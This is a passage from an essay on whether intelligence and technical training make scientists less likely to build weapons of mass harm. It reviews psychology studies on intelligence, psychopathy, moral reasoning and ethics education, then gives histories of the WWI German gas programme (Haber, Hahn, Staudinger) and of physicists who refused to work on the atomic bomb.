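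Michels did find a correlation that strong (−0.32) in one analysis, which pooled the raw data of 966 people from seven studies. Within the separate studies, the correlation was mostly around −0.1. The participants in each study may have been too similar to show the full relationship, or the studies may have recruited such different groups that pooling them created a stronger correlation than exists within any one group. Michels thinks the main analysis may be more credible than the pooled one. In any case, we can't infer much about professors of virology from these 966 people, who had an average IQ of 93 and an average score of 25 out of 40 on a psychopathy checklist for which 30 is a common cut-off.

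Michels found that the link between psychopathy and lower intelligence came from the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and a tendency to manipulate people had no relation to intelligence. This gives some support to Amodei's point about the discipline a doctorate requires. But a patient, calculating person could complete the same training without difficulty, and would be better at planning an attack than an impulsive one.

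### From intelligence to mastery

None of these meta-analyses measured technical mastery. Their participants were mostly students, ordinary adults, patients and offenders, and few can have been leading scientists. Nearly everyone in a university physics department would do well on an intelligence test, so the scores may be little help in predicting who does the best work there. Interest, persistence and good teachers matter too, and researchers would have to measure how each relates to malice.

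The relationship can also differ between groups. O'Boyle and colleagues found a correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism of 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other people. They suspected it could be quite strong within certain jobs, especially those where success depends on handling people. Callous people might rise to the top of a field that rewards ruthless competition, even if callousness and intelligence were unrelated in the general population. They might be less likely to rise in a field that depends on long, patient collaboration. Population averages cannot show which of these describes virology or AI research.

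Personality scores are also an imperfect proxy for wanting mass harm. A callous surgeon may have no wish to kill anyone, since he would gain nothing from a massacre. Kaczynski was diagnosed with schizophrenia, not psychopathy, and Aum's scientists acted as part of a movement that told them whom to attack and why.

Premise 1 is therefore correct that malice among experts is rare. Thousands of people have had dangerous skills for decades, and very few are known to have used them for murder. But would-be mass murderers are rare in other occupations too, so this does not show that experts are less likely than other people to want mass harm. Amodei's claim that they are less likely has much weaker support. It rests on a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, and on a plausible argument about discipline and careers that the Ivins case partly contradicts, if the FBI was right.

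## Do ability and technical training strengthen moral concern?

Premise 2 is that ability or training makes experts care more about the people a weapon would kill and act on that concern. Experts who wish nobody harm may still give those people little thought. Ability and training need separate tests because clever people might be kinder than others even before training. Values, reasoning and conduct also need separate tests because a course could improve someone's moral reasoning without changing their behaviour.

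### Intelligence and everyday generosity

For decades, almost every young man in Sweden took a test of cognitive ability before military service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked the scores of 1.2 million men to official records of their later behavior. Tax records showed whether a man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015. Electoral rolls showed whether he had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election. The vehicle register showed whether his household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

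Men with higher scores were more likely to do all three. About 17 per cent of the men gave to charity, and Elinder and Erixson found that men who scored one standard deviation higher (15 IQ points) were about 7 percentage points more likely to give. The rate rose at every step of the nine-point scale, with no sign of a decline among the most able. Men in the top group, with an IQ above 126, were more than twice as likely to give as men with average scores.

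Intelligent men might have had more public-spirited parents or better schools, so the researchers compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers, who had usually grown up in the same home and gone to the same school. They also adjusted for a personality assessment made at enlistment.

| Behaviour | Increase per 15 IQ points, all men | Increase per 15 IQ points, within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
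| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Family background therefore seems to explain a good part of the link with giving and most of the link with voting. The link with cars hardly changed, but among the twins it was only just distinguishable from chance. Genes may explain some of the remaining links, since the records did not separate identical twins from fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

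Elinder and Erixson discuss the theory that giving costs intelligent people less because they can more easily earn the money back. If that were the main reason, their generosity would be weak evidence of what they would do when holding back could end a career. Adjusting for income and education barely changed the twin results, which counts against the theory. Still, all three acts required very little sacrifice, such as a $20 gift or an hour spent voting, compared with turning down the job that a physicist has spent ten years preparing for.

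The evidence is less consistent when money is directly at stake. Elinder and Erixson list laboratory games in which more intelligent people gave strangers less, others in which they gave more, and a few in which giving was unrelated to intelligence. In a 2013 experiment, more intelligent players were more likely to betray a partner in a game played only once, so the partner could not retaliate.

### Weaker moral values?

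By contrast, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that people in the United Kingdom with higher cognitive ability tended to have weaker moral concerns. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes their two studies, in which 463 and then 857 adults took a moral questionnaire and tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to six intuitive concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

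More intelligent people endorsed all six moral values less strongly, contrary to one hypothesis, which predicted that they would value care and equality more and the other four less. The associations were modest but nearly identical in the two samples, and they did not differ between men and women.

The Swedish and British findings can both be true, because one concerns everyday conduct and the other stated values. Someone who agrees only mildly that compassion is a great virtue may still donate every month, while someone who agrees strongly may never donate. According to Dolan, analytic thinking may weaken the quick emotional reactions on which moral intuitions depend. A person with weak moral intuitions could still decide to give after reasoning about it.

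But the difference between conduct and values cannot be the whole explanation. Elinder and Erixson also surveyed 581 of the men who had taken the military test, and those who scored one standard deviation higher rated their own altruism 0.15 standard deviations higher. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports a similar result from more than 15,000 Australian adults. More intelligent participants put more weight on benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and less on security, tradition and conformity.

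The questionnaires may account for some of the disagreement. People with lower test scores tend to agree more readily with survey statements on any subject, and this habit could make intelligent people look less committed to all six foundations. Researchers often remove this effect from surveys of personal values by scoring answers relative to each respondent's own average. If the habit explains the British result, that result is weaker evidence about conscience than it first appears.

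On balance, intelligent people seem somewhat more generous in small things, which fits the very weak negative link between intelligence and psychopathy. The evidence on whether they hold stronger moral values is mixed.

### Moral reasoning

Education might also strengthen conscience by teaching people to reason better about moral questions. Most research on moral reasoning, which is how a person judges what is right in a described case, descends from the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. From the 1950s he presented boys with dilemmas. In the most famous one, Heinz's wife is dying, and he cannot raise the money for the only effective drug, which a chemist is selling for ten times what it costs to make. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

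Kohlberg cared less about the answer than about the reason for it. He sorted the reasons into six stages:

1. Punishment: Heinz should not steal, because he would go to prison.
2. Self-interest and exchange: he should steal if he needs his wife more than he fears the sentence.
3. Approval: a good husband would do it, and his family would think badly of him if he didn't.
4. Law and order: society would fall apart if everyone broke the law when desperate.
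5. Rights and the social contract: laws exist to protect people, and a right to life outweighs a right to property.
6. Universal principle: he should do what anyone would accept without knowing whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the chemist.

According to Kohlberg, people move through the stages in this order, and many never get past the fourth. Few of the people he studied reached the sixth, and his team eventually stopped scoring it.

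In the 1970s James Rest turned the interview into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Readers see a dilemma and 12 considerations that might bear on it, and rank the four they find most important. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from the highest stages. For example, a reader who ranks such considerations first and third scores 6 of the 10 points, or 60 per cent, on that dilemma.

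Scores rise steeply with education. In Rest's figures, pupils in early secondary school averaged about 22, university students about 42, medical students about 50, and graduate students in moral philosophy and political science about 65. In large mixed samples, years of education accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. If the test measures moral growth, this is the best evidence for premise 2.

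Scores on the Defining Issues Test, Rest's measure of moral reasoning, may partly reflect verbal ability and political views. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow argued in 1995 that verbal ability could explain much of what the test measures, since a reader has to understand an abstract sentence before ranking it highly. Rest's colleagues replied that scores still predicted other outcomes after controlling for verbal ability. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) asked right-wing students in Britain to answer as a left-wing radical would, and their scores went up. The students presumably already had the reasoning skill, and their original answers reflected a different political opinion.

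Moral reasoning is linked less strongly and less consistently to ability than to education. The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) describes studies in which gifted adolescents did better on the Defining Issues Test than their classmates, but notes that researchers often did not define "gifted". One study of 129 German children aged six to eight found no correlation between intelligence and the reasons they gave for condemning theft or bullying. The research most relevant to frontier builders examined teenagers in Finland who had competed in academic olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The psychologist Kirsi Tirri concluded that high intellectual ability did not predict mature moral judgement about dilemmas in science. She thought such judgement also required motivation and sensitivity to other people.

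### From reasoning to conduct

Even a perfect measure of moral reasoning would not show whether people act on it. In 1980 Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies that compared moral reasoning with behaviour, and 57 of them found some relationship. The correlation is typically around 0.3, so reasoning accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If two people were picked at random, the better reasoner would behave better about 60 per cent of the time.

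A few studies have examined acts closer to restraint. Haan, Smith and Block (1968) tested students at Berkeley after the Free Speech Movement, in which hundreds of students occupied a university building and let the police arrest them. Students who reasoned at the highest stages had joined the sit-in unusually often, but so had men who reasoned at one of the lowest. Some protesters apparently acted on a principle about rights and others out of anger at how the university had treated them. It would be similarly hard to tell from the signatures on a petition whether employees had signed out of principle or grievance.

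Professional ethicists offer a more demanding test, since they have as much training in moral reasoning as anyone. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed more than 500 ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments across five American states. They asked about behavior including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, phoning one's mother and eating meat. They checked some of the answers, for instance by looking up voting records and seeing who replied to emails they had sent posing as students.

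The ethicists behaved no better overall than the other two groups. Their views were sometimes stricter, most clearly about meat. About 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance.

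In an earlier study of academic libraries, Schwitzgebel found that specialised ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy, though he could not tell who had taken them. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was meat, which the ethicists both disapproved of more and reported eating less.

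These results do not prove that ethical training is useless, because all the professors were highly educated and ethics may attract people who need reminding to behave well. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, so a philosopher who discovers a demanding duty compares herself with her colleagues and feels less pressure to fulfill it. If he is right, a weapons scientist's conduct will depend a good deal on what others in the laboratory consider normal.

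### What an engineering degree does

Technical training might even weaken moral concern. The best-known evidence is *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, a 2014 paper by the sociologist Erin Cech. She surveyed 326 engineering students at four American colleges, more than half of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked how much professional and ethical responsibilities mattered to a successful career, and how much it mattered to understand the consequences of technology and how people use machines. A fourth measure, which she called social consciousness, covered how important it was to the students personally to improve society, help people in need, promote racial understanding and be active in the community.

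Students' concern for public welfare declined during their studies. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same project, found that the importance they placed on understanding technology's consequences had dropped from 4.39 to 3.94 on a five-point scale by their third year. The importance they placed on professional and ethical responsibilities dropped only from 4.31 to 4.19. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education* reports that interest in public welfare did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs.

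Cech blames a professional culture that treats social questions as a distraction from "real" engineering. First-year students in the 2010 analysis gave their programmes 3.73 out of 4 for emphasis on the foundations of mathematics and science, but 2.81 for ethical and social issues. In the 2014 study, students whose programmes put more emphasis on those issues later showed more concern on all four measures. But the students rated the emphasis themselves, and those who care about ethics may notice it more often in lectures.

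Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, found no such decline. They surveyed students at four other American universities in 2015, 2017 and 2019, from the first term to the last, and included four questions very similar to those in Cech's social consciousness scale. Cech's students had fallen from 2.94 to 2.74 on a four-point scale, but the scores in this study barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95.

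Other answers in the later study suggest a slight improvement. Students correctly answered an average of 5.6 of eight questions on engineering ethics at the start and 5.9 at the end, and more students came to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Health and safety ranked first among seven engineering considerations in every survey. Social considerations always ranked last, although the question was so vague that students may not have understood it.

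The results may differ for several reasons. Cech's students entered college in 2003, many of them at a single elite institution. Those in the later study were students during the 2016 presidential election and an intense national argument about race, and Howland and colleagues think this may have kept social questions on their minds. Only 226 of the 757 students who answered the first survey completed all three. On the first survey, these 226 answered much like the students who later dropped out, but students who keep answering surveys about ethics may still be unusual.

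Neither study followed students of other subjects, so neither can separate the effect of studying engineering from the effect of getting four years older. Earlier surveys that Howland and colleagues cite found engineering students less committed to social action than their peers, but that gap could have existed before the students started their courses. Neither study found much growth in concern for the public, which premise 2 requires, and the more favourable one found that it stayed level.

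Howland and colleagues also describe an earlier project that measured moral reasoning and conduct in the same students. It surveyed 3,914 engineering undergraduates at 18 institutions, 450 of whom responded again two years later. By then, those students scored higher on the Defining Issues Test and did more voluntary work, but they were also more likely to cheat.

### How scientists decide

Michael Mumford's research group at the University of Oklahoma studied people closer to the front of their fields. In *Current Issues and Directions in Ethics Instruction for Scientists and Engineers*, Mumford and Antes describe ethical decision-making as problem-solving, in which a scientist first notices an ethical issue, then predicts the results of various responses, and then draws on past experience to choose one. In the group's test, participants read about a realistic problem at work and pick two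 of eight plausible-sounding responses. The problems concern handling data, running studies, dealing with colleagues and managing money.

If making ethical decisions is a kind of problem-solving, good problem-solvers should be better at it. Mumford and his colleagues gave 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences the test and exercises in creative thinking. Students who did better on the creative exercises also decided more ethically in all four areas. The later steps of creative work, such as generating ideas and monitoring whether a solution is working, mattered most. A plausible explanation is that an inventive student who has promised too much to a funder can think of more ways out, including honest ones.

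Inventive people can think of more excuses too. Liu, Lee and colleagues, in *Employee creativity can be a double-edged sword*, found that creative employees were more likely to act unethically in certain situations. They connect this with moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of feeling responsible for what they do. A chemist with a large grant and a doubtful project needs excuses in a way the students in Oklahoma did not, because the students had nothing to gain from a bad answer.

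Where scientists work also seems to matter. Mumford's group asked 102 first-year doctoral students about their experiences, including the quality of professional leadership, the lack of rewards and the pressure of competition. They also asked how the students perceived their department's climate, such as how fair it was and how much people quarrelled. Both sets of answers helped to predict ethical decisions, but the students' experiences were the better predictor.

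However, *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-making* found that neither pressure to perform nor workplace conflict affected how ethical people's decisions were. Participants who identified the most critical consequences of a problem made more ethical choices. Technical mastery might therefore encourage ethical decisions, since experts are often the first to see what a device could do, though they may not foresee how a government will use it.

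If ethical decisions depend on skill, teaching should improve them. Mumford and Antes combined 26 results from ethics courses in the sciences, covering 3,041 people, and found an average improvement of 0.42 standard deviations. Courses that taught people to work through problems produced the largest improvement, 0.52. Those based on moral development, the tradition of Kohlberg and Rest, produced only 0.17.

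The courses that universities required were more disappointing. Mumford and Antes tested 53 students before and after these research ethics courses at several leading American universities. The students' decisions did not improve in any of the four areas and became worse in business practices. After the course, students more often chose responses that involved deceiving people, retaliating or avoiding responsibility. Mumford and Antes suspect that ethics courses can teach people to protect themselves. Their own two-day course produced moderate to large gains among 59 graduate students, but they designed both the course and the test, and tested the students as soon as the course ended.

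Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities*, looked for longer-lasting effects. They surveyed 65 engineers who had taken an optional ethics course at Virginia Tech between 2010 and 2020 and 68 from the same department who had not. Those who had taken it placed more importance on contact with the people their work affects. Yet 35 per cent of them admitted to knowingly behaving unethically, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The course may have made them more honest about their past, or people who felt guilty about past conduct may have been more likely to enrol. The study had no responses from before the course, so it could not test either explanation.

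### Generosity and refusal

None of these studies measured whether leading researchers turn down work when doing so requires a sacrifice. A direct test would observe people at the top of their fields when they are offered well-funded, prestigious work that they have moral reasons to decline. The most able group in the Swedish registers probably includes about 50,000 men, but few of them can ever have had such an offer. The doctoral students in Oklahoma had not yet established their careers, and they gave up nothing by refusing on a questionnaire to falsify data.

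Results from small acts may not carry over to large ones. Someone who readily gives $20 to charity may hesitate to decline a project if that means losing a laboratory, a team of students and the chance to solve a problem first. A master is also likely to find the work itself more tempting than an average engineer would, because the master can expect to succeed at it. Even an honest answer to an ethics questionnaire may not predict what someone does when offered such a project.

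Even real generosity could lead a scientist to do harm. The Swedish men who voted and gave to charity were serving their community, and in wartime the same public spirit may lead a chemist to offer the army a new weapon. He can work on poison gas while caring deeply about other people and reasoning at one of Kohlberg's higher stages about the lives a quick victory would save.

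## Chemical weapons: doing harm for a cause thought good

Fritz Haber was among the ablest chemists of his generation, and he did more than anyone else to bring poison gas into modern war. Before 1914 he laid the scientific basis for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which later made cheap fertiliser possible. He also directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin. He volunteered as soon as war broke out. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) quotes a letter in which he told a Swedish colleague that Germans saw it as their "ethical duty" to defeat their enemies with all their strength. He hoped for a peace that would make another such war impossible for generations. Nothing in the letter suggests malice. According to premise 3, such a man should hold back when he sees that his work is dangerous.

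### Haber and the attack at Ypres

The German army began looking for chemical weapons without Haber. In September 1914 its chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to find a way to break the stalemate in the trenches. The committee's first products were irritants that had almost no effect, so Falkenhayn decided to use something lethal. Haber had joined the committee by then, and Friedrich and James credit him with proposing chlorine. According to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, Falkenhayn approached Haber with the idea of releasing the gas from canisters.

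Whoever had the idea, Haber made himself indispensable to carrying it out. Szöllösi-Janze (2017) describes him in *The Scientist as Expert* as a mediator who could talk to generals, company directors and scientists in their own terms. He won over reluctant officers and recruited physicists, chemists and meteorologists for special gas troops.

Germany had ratified two treaties that restricted chemical weapons. The Hague Convention of 1899 banned projectiles meant to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and the 1907 convention banned "poison or poisoned weapons". After the war, Haber told a committee of the German parliament that Germany had broken neither. He argued that the first attacks had used cylinders, which are not projectiles, and that the ban covered only shells that held nothing but poison, whereas the later gas shells also contained explosives. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics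 of Chemical Weapons Research*, replies that the cylinders clearly violated the 1907 rule, which is not limited to projectiles. The legal argument may also have been an afterthought. According to Friedrich and James, Haber would have preferred shells from the start and accepted cylinders because the army wanted to save ammunition. He also regarded interpreting the treaties as Falkenhayn's responsibility.

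On 22 April 1915, the gas troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, after the wind had forced them to abandon seven earlier attempts. Haber served on their commander's small staff and supervised the science. The attack reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured about 5,000, though Schummer puts the deaths in the hundreds. The Kaiser promoted Haber to captain. By 1918 his institute had grown from fewer than 20 employees to about 2,000, including about 150 scientists. Across Germany, around 1,000 scientists were working on gas.

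Patriotism cannot fully explain this effort. Almost all German scientists believed the war was just, as Szöllösi-Janze points out, but few devoted themselves to it as Haber did. She thinks his sense of power mattered more. In 1933 he recalled having been "one of the mightiest men in Germany". He also enjoyed the intellectual challenge, and wrote in 1919 that gas had turned warfare from a game of checkers into chess. A mediocre chemist would have been much less exposed to either temptation.

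### Hahn, Franck and Hertz

Haber's recruits included three future Nobel laureates: the chemist Otto Hahn, who later co-discovered nuclear fission, and the physicists James Franck and Gustav Hertz. Friedrich and James list all three among the men who carried out the attack at Ypres. But the protective-equipment company Ouvry says they were in Champagne that day, studying another possible site.

Hahn and Franck risked their own safety by helping to test gas masks in chambers filled with poison. Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021) describes how Hahn objected, when Haber first explained the plan to use gas, that it would violate the Hague Convention. But by July 1915 he was monitoring gas attacks on the eastern front.

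There Hahn saw Russian soldiers dying slowly and tried to save them with the Germans' own breathing equipment, but could not. "I felt profoundly ashamed", he wrote in his autobiography. Yet he continued the work, even after Haber told him early in 1918 that the war was lost. Hahn is a clear counterexample to premise 3, because he knew the law and pitied the victims he saw, but did not stop.

Histories of the programme rarely quote Franck or Hertz on their own part in it. Franck did say in the 1950s that Haber's gas work had surely contributed to the suicide of Haber's wife. In 1945 he led a group of scientists who objected to the American plans for using the atomic bomb.

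### Four arguments for gas

Haber and others defended gas with four arguments, and none of them requires any ill will.

The argument from duty has three premises: Germany was fighting a just war, a citizen owes his country all his skill in a just war, and no other duty limits the weapons he may make. Haber liked to cite Archimedes, who was said to have served mankind in peace and his home in war. He seems never to have questioned the first premise, because he took the morality of the state for granted. Some German officers objected to the third, that no other duty limits the choice of weapons. One general called gas "unchivalrous", and another found it "repulsive" to poison the enemy like rats but went ahead for the sake of victory, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fritz Haber's Experiments in Life and Death*. Haber did not share the officers' scruples and helped to persuade them to set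 those scruples aside.

Haber also argued that gas was humane because it would shorten the war and spare millions of men from artillery and machine guns. That could be true only if gas broke the stalemate before the enemy could protect its troops or use gas itself. Friedrich and James report that Haber and the generals ignored the few people who warned them that the Allies would soon retaliate. Less than a day after the attack at Ypres, the British commander in France asked London for similar weapons, and his army first used gas that September.

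In 1917 Haber told General Ludendorff that introducing mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win the war within a year. The army introduced it that July, the French were producing their own a year later, and the war lasted until November 1918. Haber objected because he expected the escalation to fail, not out of restraint, and he stayed in charge of the research.

The third argument compares gas with ordinary weapons. The University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* quotes Haber telling a group of officers in 1920 that gas was "not in the least more cruel than flying pieces of metal". He said it killed relatively few of its victims and mutilated none, though he admitted there were no statistics yet on later illness. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Americans who defended gas often said that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with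 3 per cent of gas casualties.

These figures are uncertain. The American munitions official's death rate of 3 or 4 per cent was for armies with masks, and the Russians Hahn saw had little protection. Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 killed and 1.3 million injured by gas in the whole war, a death rate of between 6 and 7 per cent. Schummer cites about 300,000 killed and one million injured, a rate of 23 per cent, and warns that nobody can reliably tell deaths from gas apart from deaths from shell fragments. Gas may therefore have killed a much smaller share of its casualties than shells did, or nearly the same share.

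Many people at the time rejected the comparison. In a lecture reported in *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004), the historian Daniel Kevles described a poll in which Americans overwhelmingly opposed chemical weapons. Albert Einstein, a friend of Haber's, later said that warfare "cannot be humanized. It can only be abolished." Einstein had an office in Haber's institute during the war, but there is no record of his criticising Haber's gas work.

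The fourth argument is an early form of the race argument. French troops had fired grenades filled with an irritant in August 1914, and Haber maintained that the grenades had the same purpose as his chlorine, to drive soldiers out of their trenches. The German parliamentary committee agreed that France had broken the rules first and that Germany had merely responded. Schummer answers that the Hague Conventions made no exception for retaliation. The French grenades had done little harm, so the chlorine attack at Ypres went far beyond a response in kind.

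The people who warned of retaliation had in effect reversed the race argument, since they expected German gas to lead to Allied gas. They were right. British politicians debated whether Ypres justified using gas in return, and by May the Ministry of Munitions had a chemical committee. The Allies might have turned to lethal gas eventually without Ypres. But a British chemist who joined the work that summer could truthfully say that the enemy was already using such weapons. When Haber proposed chlorine, he could only predict that the enemy would use them, and his work helped make that prediction come true.

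### Those who declined or protested

The physicist Max Born, later one of the founders of quantum mechanics, turned down every offer of gas work. Szöllösi-Janze names six eminent or soon-to-be eminent scientists who joined the gas troops, and Born as the only one who refused. He still helped the German war effort by developing radio equipment for aircraft. His refusal shows that a scientist could turn down gas work and find other war work, though in a less glamorous post. Born later refused to work on the atomic bomb as well.

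Hermann Staudinger, an organic chemist who later founded polymer science, protested from outside the programme. He had taught at the same technical university as Haber before moving to neutral Switzerland in 1912. In 1914 he refused to sign a manifesto in which 93 German intellectuals defended their country's conduct. In 1917 he argued in an essay that Germany would lose because its enemies had greater industrial power, and he urged the military leadership to seek peace. Haber accused him of harming Germany, and Staudinger in turn criticised Haber's gas work.

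In a memorandum quoted in TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No*, Staudinger wrote that chemists would have a duty to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology. This reverses Haber's argument from duty by making expert knowledge a reason to warn people about a weapon instead of a reason to build it. Staudinger's expertise probably helped him judge what the enemy's industry could produce, though Haber was at least as well placed to do so. Nobody in Zurich was asking Staudinger to make gas, so he kept his post, although his protest angered German colleagues.

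Richard Willstätter won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1915. According to Ouvry, he opposed the war but agreed to work on protection against gas, and he developed filters for gas masks. This work may have eased his conscience, and it certainly saved German lives. It also helped the attackers, since soldiers with good masks could advance into ground that their own side had just gassed.

Many accounts count Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, among the protesters. She was a chemist and the first woman to receive a doctorate from the University of Breslau. She took her own life on the night of 1 May 1915, after a gathering where Haber celebrated the attack at Ypres. The German Chemical Society's *Biography of Clara Immerwahr* says she had publicly called the development of poison gas a "perversion of science".

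Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017), in *Clara Immerwahr*, traced that phrase to a 1967 book by Morris Goran, who gave no source for it. They found some support for the idea that Immerwahr died in protest. Franck believed the gas work had played a part, and a cousin recalled that she had told his wife about its "gruesome effects", especially the tests on animals. But both men were speaking some 40 years later.

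Letters from within days of Clara Haber's death suggest that her marriage was a cause. Hahn's wife Edith wrote that Haber had treated Clara badly or at least with indifference, and the physicist Lise Meitner wrote that Clara had recently spoken of being unhappy with him. Clara had made a similar complaint in a 1909 letter, before the war. The headmaster of her son's school even remembered her coming to tell him about the success at Ypres. The institute's mechanic claimed that she had found Haber with another woman that night, but he too was speaking decades later, and the woman denied having been there.

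No farewell letter survives. Her husband's work may have added to her despair, but the evidence is too weak to count her death as a moral protest. The story's popularity is another example of how readily people remember dissenters, though she may not have been one.

### American chemists and the Geneva Protocol

The United States entered the war in 1917 and set up a Chemical Warfare Service, which involved some 700 chemists and more than 20 academic institutions. According to Kevles's lecture, as reported by Crowley, the American gas chemists "displayed no moral anguish about their wartime role". Kevles adds that they agreed with Haber's description of gas as "a higher form of killing", but Szöllösi-Janze notes that the phrase does not appear in the historical sources on Haber.

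These chemists had joined after two years of gas attacks by both sides, when the race argument was at its most persuasive, so their conduct after the war is more revealing. In 1925 governments negotiated the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) points out that the protocol did not address manufacturing or stockpiling. It therefore would not have closed any laboratories.

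The American Chemical Society nevertheless opposed ratification. It lobbied Congress alongside the chemical industry, veterans' groups and General Amos Fries, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*. Fries had told Congress that deadlier weapons would make people give up fighting sooner. President Coolidge, the War Department and the Navy all supported the treaty, as did General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

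The leading body of American chemists thus viewed gas more favourably than the country's most famous soldier did, even though no enemy was attacking. Some of its leaders presumably believed that gas was the more humane weapon, an argument that had persuaded many veterans. Chemists also stood to lose money and standing if the public came to see their wartime work as a crime. We can infer little from the society's position about its ordinary members, many of whom may have had no strong opinion.

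### Did skill make a difference?

At least eight scientists who worked on the German gas programme or advised it had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one: Haber, Hahn, Franck, Hertz, Willstätter, Nernst, Fischer and Wieland. Born and Staudinger, who objected, won theirs in the 1950s. Exceptional scientific ability was therefore common among the participants and present among the objectors, so it cannot explain why some took part and others objected.

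It is harder to say whether skill made refusal more or less likely. Szöllösi-Janze names seven scientists, and one refusal among them would be a rate of about 14 per cent. But she chose them because they were well known, and historians probably have no comparable figure for the hundreds of ordinary chemists whom the army and the dye companies approached.

Other differences between the two groups seem more important. Staudinger already rejected his country's case for the war and lived abroad. Born had other useful work to go to. Hahn was an infantry officer when Haber sent for him, and many of the recruits were bored in the trenches and glad to try an exciting new kind of warfare. Those who took part also kept their colleagues' respect. Haber received his Nobel Prize in 1919, for the ammonia process, and two leading gas chemists, Charles Moureu of France and William Pope of Britain, became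 the first two presidents of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry.

Haber's and Staudinger's conduct over gas was a misleading guide to how they later acted under the Nazis. In 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish scientists. Haber, who was of Jewish descent but exempt because of his war service, resigned rather than dismiss his colleagues. Two years later Staudinger became a patron member of the SS, a Nazi party paramilitary organisation.

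## The atomic bomb: who refused, who left and who objected

The Nazi dismissals of 1933 drove many physicists out of Germany, including Max Born and James Franck. By the end of the decade, chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, and the exiles feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves ran for the army. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed the reactors that made plutonium, and others worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the army enriched uranium.

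The argument for building a weapon before a rival does has rarely been stronger than it was for the atomic bomb. The rival was Nazi Germany, which still had some of the world's best physicists, and nobody outside Germany knew how far they had got.

### Those who refused

Born wanted Hitler destroyed and accepted that only force could do it. But he thought killing civilians and wrecking their homes was "absurd and detestable" (Watkins, 2011, *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*), and he turned down the British bomb project. He advised Klaus Fuchs, a younger German physicist working with him in Edinburgh, to do the same. Fuchs joined anyway, moved on to Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

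Lise Meitner belonged to the team that discovered fission until she fled from Berlin to Sweden. As an X-ray technician in the First World War, she had seen what weapons did to soldiers. When the British physicists leaving for America invited her to join them, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb." She faced prejudice as a woman scientist in Sweden, so the invitation probably offered her better work than she had, and she may have given up more than Born did by refusing.

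Franco Rasetti had worked in Rome with Enrico Fermi, who became one of the project's leading physicists. Rasetti went to Laval University in Quebec, which had no physics department, and told his former colleagues that he objected to using nuclear research for war. Leon Katz, a Canadian physicist, was improving the accuracy of the US Navy's guns when he declined an offer to work on the bomb, so he evidently did not object to weapons in general.

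Watkins writes as an admirer and takes much of this from memoirs and biographies. Some of them were written long after Hiroshima, and the people involved may have remembered their reasons as neater than they were at the time.

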